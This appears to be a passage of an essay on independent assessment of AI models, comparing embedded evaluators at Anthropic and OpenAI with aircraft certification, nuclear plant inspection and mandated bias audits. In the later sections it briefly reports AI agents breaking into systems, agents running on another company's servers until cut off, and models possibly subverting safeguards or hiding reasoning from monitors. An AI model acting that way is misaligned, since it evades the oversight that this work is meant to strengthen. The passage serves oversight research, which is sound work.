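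The FAA set up this review after two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. A longer investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure led to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report, which is more critical of both Boeing and the FAA than the review, but the two agree on most of the facts about certification.

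The FAA gave Boeing more of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as the project went on. It initially let Boeing's authorised staff handle about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how each part of the aircraft would meet the rules. By November 2016, it had handed over 79 of the 91 plans (87%).

The documents the FAA at first reserved for its own approval included two safety assessments covering MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both crashes. The FAA delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

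The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepts delegation in principle. Most aviation authorities delegate, and manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better than almost anyone else. But a regulator has to understand a design well enough to choose what to delegate, and the reviewers concluded that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough. They believed that more FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer.

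### How MCAS outgrew its safety documents

MCAS, short for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Boeing introduced it to correct the 737 MAX's handling in certain high-speed manoeuvres. The original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet.

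Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a change that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment still didn't describe the expanded function.

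MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

Part of the safety calculation was also questionable. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. Boeing reached this figure partly by assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. This adjustment makes sense only if the failure is harmless outside those conditions, but both crashes followed ordinary take-offs. The reviewers wrote that Boeing's method was not a standard industry approach.

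### What the FAA didn't know

On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware that MCAS had been made stronger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew.

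Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a plan to present it as an addition to an existing system, because "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that it was new. Extra pilot training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff observed the expanded function during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned it. The reviewers plausibly explain how both accounts could be true. They say Boeing spread information about MCAS across many documents and told different groups at the FAA about different parts of it. As a result, Boeing could have disclosed almost every fact without anyone at the FAA understanding the danger.

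Boeing's own staff noticed the hazards. In December 2015, an engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, as happened in both crashes. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the launch went ahead even though people inside the company had identified the risk.

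### The four-second pilot

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots responding correctly within four seconds of MCAS going wrong. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. After a little over nine seconds, the stabiliser would have moved the full 2.5 degrees.

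The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance, which dates to at least the 1960s. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do, whereas the pilots of the two aircraft that crashed had to work out the problem while several other warnings were going off.

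Boeing had direct evidence against the assumption before it made MCAS stronger. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents from 2015 on but never told the FAA, partly because no rule specifically required it to.

Pilots could recover from the fault. It occurred on the same aircraft the day before the Indonesian crash, and the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The next day's crew had no such help, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before they lost control. Nobody had measured how often an ordinary crew would find the right response in time, though the safety assessment needed that figure.

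After the Indonesian crash, the FAA reviewed Boeing's disclosures about MCAS and found gaps, but a draft report found no breach of the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes this as proof that the rules were inadequate. The reviewers similarly point out that the parts of complex systems can interact in ways the rules don't anticipate.

### The 2020 reform and the door-plug audit

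In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) promoted a bill to reform certification, and Congress passed a compromise version that December. Two of the law's provisions deal directly with what went wrong with MCAS. One requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The other stops the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

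On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). The head of the FAA said the problems went beyond paperwork to how workers managed tools and the order in which they worked.

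The door-plug failure is weak evidence about whether the reform worked, because it was a manufacturing fault and the law mostly concerned how the FAA approves designs. It resembles the PIP case more than MCAS, because the product did not match the certified design, although PIP changed its product deliberately.

The audit suggests that the FAA's ordinary inspections were too shallow. The agency told FLYING that this audit "went above and beyond" its standard inspection process (*FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues*). An inspector who picked ten of the 89 items at random and examined them equally closely would have had less than a 1% chance of missing every failure. Some of the problems may have been new, but it's hard to believe that a third of the items had only just started failing. Either earlier inspectors looked less closely or Boeing didn't fix what they found.

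Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the FAA gave its summary of the findings to the two companies but did not publish it (Fortune, *Boeing audit turns up ‘multiple instances’ of ‘non-compliance issues,’ FAA says*, 2024). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) later obtained some details. The FAA had recorded 23 examples of employees failing to follow processes or lacking proficiency. In Boeing's May 2024 staff survey, only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards despite schedule pressure.

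### If the public gets a different AI model

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the TÜV system as a model for AI. TÜV began after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. Under the plan, AI companies would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. A similar fund would have prevented PIP from choosing its own certifier, but an independently chosen certifier who read the same documents might still have missed the silicone.

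An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it gave auditors one version of a model and customers another. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did when AISI received a misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5.

Software is in one way easier to check than silicone, because an auditor can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and later compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. If the two match, the weights are almost certainly identical. But the auditor needs access to the servers, and the fingerprint doesn't cover filters, standing instructions or tools unless the auditor includes those too.

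An auditor could also open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and repeat some of the tests, much like buying an implant off the shelf. This method is much better at detecting large differences between the audited and public versions than small ones. If the audited version refused 95% of a set of harmful requests and the public version refuses 85%, sending 200 requests to each would usually reveal the difference. Reliably detecting a drop from 95% to 94% would take about 8,000 requests to each.

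### If the model changes after the audit

A fingerprint of a model's weights may not reveal a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS. Suppose auditors test an AI agent that works for ten minutes at a time and needs permission to send messages, and they conclude that it's safe because a supervisor would catch its mistakes. The developer then lets it work overnight and send messages freely. The weights haven't changed and the auditors' test results are still accurate, but the supervisor may not see the first mistake until morning.

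This agent's safety case assumes that supervisors will respond quickly to a problem, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. OpenAI's agents had about two days on Hugging Face's servers before Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut them off. An auditor should therefore measure how long supervisors take to notice a problem during ordinary work, without warning them about the test.

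Developers update models too often to repeat a full audit each time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends basing the depth of a new assessment on how much a change affects the whole aircraft, and the same principle would suit AI. A developer could rerun quick tests after every update and bring auditors back after a large change, such as giving the model new permissions.

Small changes can also add up. US rules let a manufacturer reassess only the parts of an aircraft that a change affects, and the first 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of a design from 1967. The reviewers found that this process handled individual changes well but not their cumulative effects. Suppose an AI developer calls back its auditors only when an update raises the rate of dangerous failures by more than 10%. Twelve updates that each raise it by 5% would raise it by about 80% in total without ever triggering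 an audit. The developer should compare each new version with the last one that auditors fully tested.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as large. Boeing benefited from describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an AI developer in a hurry would have a similar reason to call an update minor. Auditors could guard against this if they received a complete list of changes and decided for themselves what to retest.

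## Inspectors on site: nuclear plants and AI companies

An auditor who works inside a company can see changes as they happen instead of waiting for reports. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this idea borrows from American nuclear plants, where government inspectors have offices on site. The plants' operators also inspect one another. Both systems have lasted for more than 40 years, but they missed a hole growing in a reactor in Ohio.

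### The regulator's resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978. It extended the programme to every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A site usually has at least two of these resident inspectors. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read the reports that staff file when something goes wrong. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine particular subjects in more depth.

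Federal rules require the operator to give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. PIP, by contrast, knew about all of TÜV Rheinland's visits in advance.

An inspector who spends years among the same people may start to share their assumptions, so the NRC limits each inspector to about seven years at a site. NRC inspectors, their spouses and their young children can't own shares in the nuclear companies on a prohibited list. Federal law also bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company they are discussing a job with.

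Plant operators pay for most of this through compulsory fees. Industry money does less harm here than it did in Gujarat, because a plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and can order a plant to shut down, though a resident inspector has to get such an order through the agency.

### INPO and pressure among chief executives

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never been told about the earlier event. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to spread such lessons.

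INPO also sends teams to evaluate each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who spend about two weeks watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings and reports confidential, but chief executives learn at closed meetings how their plants compare with others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own jointly, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

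*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why this worked. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant, so they had good reason to press weak operators to improve. American law adds a financial reason. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, potentially more than $100 million per reactor.

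Rees also emphasises that the industry was small, and that many of INPO's leaders came from the Navy's nuclear programme and shared its strict ideas about how to run a reactor. Most electricity companies had regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. Confidentiality also let staff be frank with INPO without causing a public scandal.

INPO still needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company's managers didn't fix the problems. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's management in a message to the board, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money.

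Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors during the 1980s, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan that would resemble a small version of peer review. AI companies share some risk, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But they also compete for the same customers and researchers, so a company may gain from a rival's embarrassing accident. An electricity company had little to gain from an accident at a company in another state.

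Outsiders would also learn little from confidential peer review. A public interest group spent years in court trying to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO's system is mainly a way to change what companies do, and people outside the industry mostly have to trust that it works.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

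In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle moved. They found a hole beside it about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge.

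The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 0.6% chance of reactor core damage over the previous year. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, kept it closed for two years and spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity.

The corrosion had probably been under way for at least four years. In that time, INPO would normally have evaluated the plant about twice, and the NRC had inspectors there throughout. Among many signs of the problem, rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters so often that staff had to change them every day or two instead of monthly. During a shutdown in 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits streaming from the vessel's lid.

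The resident inspectors knew about some of these signs. The NRC's inspector general found that they had received a report about the deposits in 2000 but did not grasp its importance or follow it up. Leaks of boric acid were common at such plants, and both the NRC and FirstEnergy expected the acid to dry into harmless powder on the hot lid. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it had less reason to look closely.

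More access would not have corrected that assumption, because the inspectors already had access to the plant and the photographs existed. Someone needed to ask what would happen if the deposits stayed wet, or to insist on cleaning the lid and looking at the metal underneath. INPO's visitors came from plants with the same kind of equipment, which helped them recognise familiar problems but also made them likely to share the industry's mistaken beliefs.

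### From promise to contract

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge. But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with negotiations over the details told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

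Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. This might protect secrets, but it would make it very difficult for evaluators to talk confidentially with staff. Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a minor drawback if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder to compare companies using the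 same methods.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, sets out what evaluators want from AI companies. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. It calls for companies to embed several organisations, let them disclose disagreements, and give them full control of what they write. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company, and that no payment should depend on their findings.

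These conditions are sensible, but the forum's members could benefit from them. The forum is a group of 12 research organisations, and the rule on commercial business would exclude many of the large consultancies that might compete with them.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network).

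A new architecture could matter for safety because it might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. METR might notice the effect in the model's transcripts but be unable to investigate the cause.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need permission to publish. SecureBio now has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has the third and most generous level, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

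The levels let a new evaluator earn Anthropic's trust before it sees the most sensitive material. They also give evaluators a reason to please the company. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its review. This would be less worrying if the decision depended only on security and competence, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a favourable report had also helped.

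METR had published its own terms a day before the announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also proposed studying three questions inside a developer: whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

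The first two are good uses of embedding testers, because testers who see only a finished model can't observe how training changed it or how well the company supervises its agents. METR wrote its two reports of 5 November under an earlier, separate agreement, so they don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of keeping permanent examiners at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get much larger teams. He said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

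Krell is right about rare problems, but he understates what a small team can do by sampling. By the rule of three, reading 300 random transcripts would probably reveal misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of all transcripts, and six people could do that in days if the transcripts were short. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs, and to catch something that rare, the team would need to read about 70,000 transcripts. They would have to rely on automated searches, which work only if someone has thought of what to search for.

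### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that, depending on what they needed, assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, which comes to about 100 person-weeks if all of them work full time. That is more than three times what METR spent on its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

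- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The last claim is important because if a model could plan an attack on the safeguards without leaving readable signs, a search that found no attempts inside OpenAI would be weak evidence that there had been none. Apollo could give the claim some support by training models to subvert safeguards and checking whether OpenAI's monitors caught them, as researchers do in auditing games.

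Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects what readers can judge.

A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But there may be no written record of some of the most useful things an employee could tell an assessor, such as that a manager ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to.

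Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the agreements support much of the article's criticism. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. thezvi reaches a similar conclusion but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original pledge.

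Goodfire studies the internals of models, and will use its own software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire may end up judging corrections it helped make, so another organisation should assess whether they worked.

### Who pays, and who might offer a job

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture had bought, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

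Accenture also makes money when other businesses use Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture that December and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The two companies have since launched a cybersecurity product, which Accenture promotes alongside its "ready-made bench of Claude experts". If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, its parent company, Accenture, could lose sales.

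This conflicts with the open letter's condition on commercial business. NPR found that the press releases about the appointment did not address the conflict. Anthropic's own criteria also require independence, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it as examples of what would disqualify an evaluator. It's hard to see how Accenture meets that standard, unless Anthropic distinguishes payment for an evaluation from other funding. Faculty may still do careful work, and its chief executive told Reuters that independence is critical, but its criticisms of Claude would deserve more weight than its praise.

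METR depends on donations. In late 2025, it said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic is discussing pilots with other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

Bak-Coleman argues that donations don't make evaluators independent. Many of the forum's members receive money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into preventing AI catastrophes. Some people have also moved between evaluators, funders and AI companies. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, advised OpenAI and later ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations.

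These ties could bias evaluators in either direction. A donor who owns part of an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears a catastrophe may prefer an alarming one. The two pressures may not cancel out, and they may affect different evaluators. Bak-Coleman shows that such ties are common but gives no example of one changing a finding. In 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that risks were low but criticised the company's evidence and public wording, which doesn't fit a simple account of either bias.

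A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds more specific gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. If a competitor of the audited company owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this, but the standard doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

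The forum could close most of these gaps by copying the rules for nuclear inspectors. METR has already disclosed that Anthropic offered a job to one of its staff, so asking other evaluators to disclose such offers seems practical. Strict limits on past employment would be harder because qualified evaluators are scarce. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to influence an evaluator.

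### Employees who talk to evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied the connection. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares confidential material, and people who lose their jobs may misunderstand why. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

The dispute could still make embedding less effective. An evaluator with six people can't read everything, so it relies on employees to point out what matters. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, they will probably avoid sensitive subjects, and the evaluator may not notice what they leave out. A rule that evaluators can meet only approved employees makes this worse, because the company knows who could have told them a given fact.

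Nuclear workers have more protection. Federal law forbids an operator to punish them for taking safety concerns to the NRC, and plants must post notices of this right. Retaliation still happens, but a worker can complain to the government and the NRC can fine the operator. The evaluators' open letter also calls for protection from retaliation. A company could start by stating in its contract that any employee may speak privately to an embedded evaluator about safety, and by letting someone outside management review the dismissal of anyone who has done so.

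### Authority, tenure and the power to stop work

| | NRC resident inspectors | INPO | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Federal law | Industry membership, reinforced by insurance | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement |
| Time on site | Permanent presence; about seven years at most for each inspector | About two weeks, roughly every two years | Since October 2026, for as long as both sides agree | Four months |
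| Publication | Public reports | Confidential reports and ratings | Public, with narrowly defined redactions | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None, but it can press executives | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |

METR's daily access at Anthropic looks fairly similar to a resident inspector's. The biggest difference is that a nuclear operator has to keep admitting its inspectors even when relations turn bad, while an AI company can decline to renew an agreement. Four months is also short by nuclear standards. It leaves little time for Apollo's staff to grow too friendly with OpenAI's, but also little time to learn how the company works before writing their reports.

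Embedded evaluators may be most useful when they find an urgent problem before anyone has been hurt. They can tell the company and, eventually, the public. But a report that takes weeks to draft and check for confidential information would come too late if the danger came from a training run due to finish within days. Contracts could at least name a senior person whom evaluators can reach the same day, and require the company to respond in writing if it decides to proceed.

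The power to stop work doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators to report on theirs and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner resisted. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost of an early shutdown to the company had strongly influenced the agency.

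FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about how thoroughly it had inspected the vessel's lid, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The regulator was therefore weighing a certain and visible cost against a danger that looked small in the company's records. An evaluator who asked an AI company to pause a large training run would face the same difficulty, but would have much less authority and would probably be relying on evidence supplied by the company.

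## Audits of AI required by law

Embedded evaluators work inside AI companies only because the companies invite them, but a law can make audits compulsory. Two such laws have been in force long enough for researchers to study the results. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires audits of very large online platforms. Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

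### What New York City's audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has allowed employers to use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

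The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the software selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, the software selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the software picks people who can do the job.

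The auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the software, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. But the employer still hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is therefore exempt, even if another employer needs an audit for the same software.

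In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit needs one, a situation they call "null compliance". Some of these employers may not have used software covered by the law, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have been looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and not published it.

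An employer could save money by hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. The published audits may therefore be an unusually favourable sample. The students found that 96% of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

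In this larger sample, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This share isn't directly comparable to the earlier, much lower figure, because a single report often contains many ratios. The reports in the students' sample averaged about 30. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports that size would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

### What the published audits are worth

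Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the applicants in the most selected group. The impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race also belonged to the first group and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6.

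Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published results and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a figure that employers may present as reassuring.

Some audits had almost no chance of finding bias in any product. The law lets auditors use test data when they don't have enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and random scores would look about equally fair whatever the software did. Another auditor gave tools pass marks on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

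Auditors also had trouble getting information. The law places its duties on employers, but most employers rent the software from vendors, who hold the data and the model. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors in *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the audit regime, described difficulty getting the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

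### The city found one problem where state auditors found 17

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

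The true gap in compliance could be larger, because all 32 companies in the review had published an audit. The review couldn't show whether companies that had published nothing were breaking the law.

For those companies, the city relied mostly on complaints. But applicants often don't know that software has scored them, and complaints were hard to file. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were following the law.

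Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult technical experts and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to commit to investigating all of the potential violations the comptroller had found. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives much the same account of the comptroller's findings.

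The comptroller's review worked like the back-checks in Gujarat, but it covered only documents, so it probably missed problems that can't be found without access to the software. It still found many more potential violations than the city had, and a regulator could do such reviews routinely at little cost.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), very large online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are meeting their duties under the Act. These duties include removing illegal content, protecting children and reducing wider risks to society. The European Commission decides which services are large enough to qualify, so a platform, unlike a New York employer, can't avoid an audit by reinterpreting the rules.

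Most platforms hired large professional services firms, and the first 19 published their audits in late 2024. Of those 19 platforms, 18 received adverse or qualified opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. An adverse opinion means the auditor found serious non-compliance, while a qualified opinion means the company complied except in certain respects, which can be minor.

These results show that auditors sometimes give negative opinions of the clients who pay them. Large audit firms have reputations to protect, and a platform may not mind a critical finding that it can fix cheaply. How auditors handled the most contentious questions is therefore more informative than how many negative opinions they gave.

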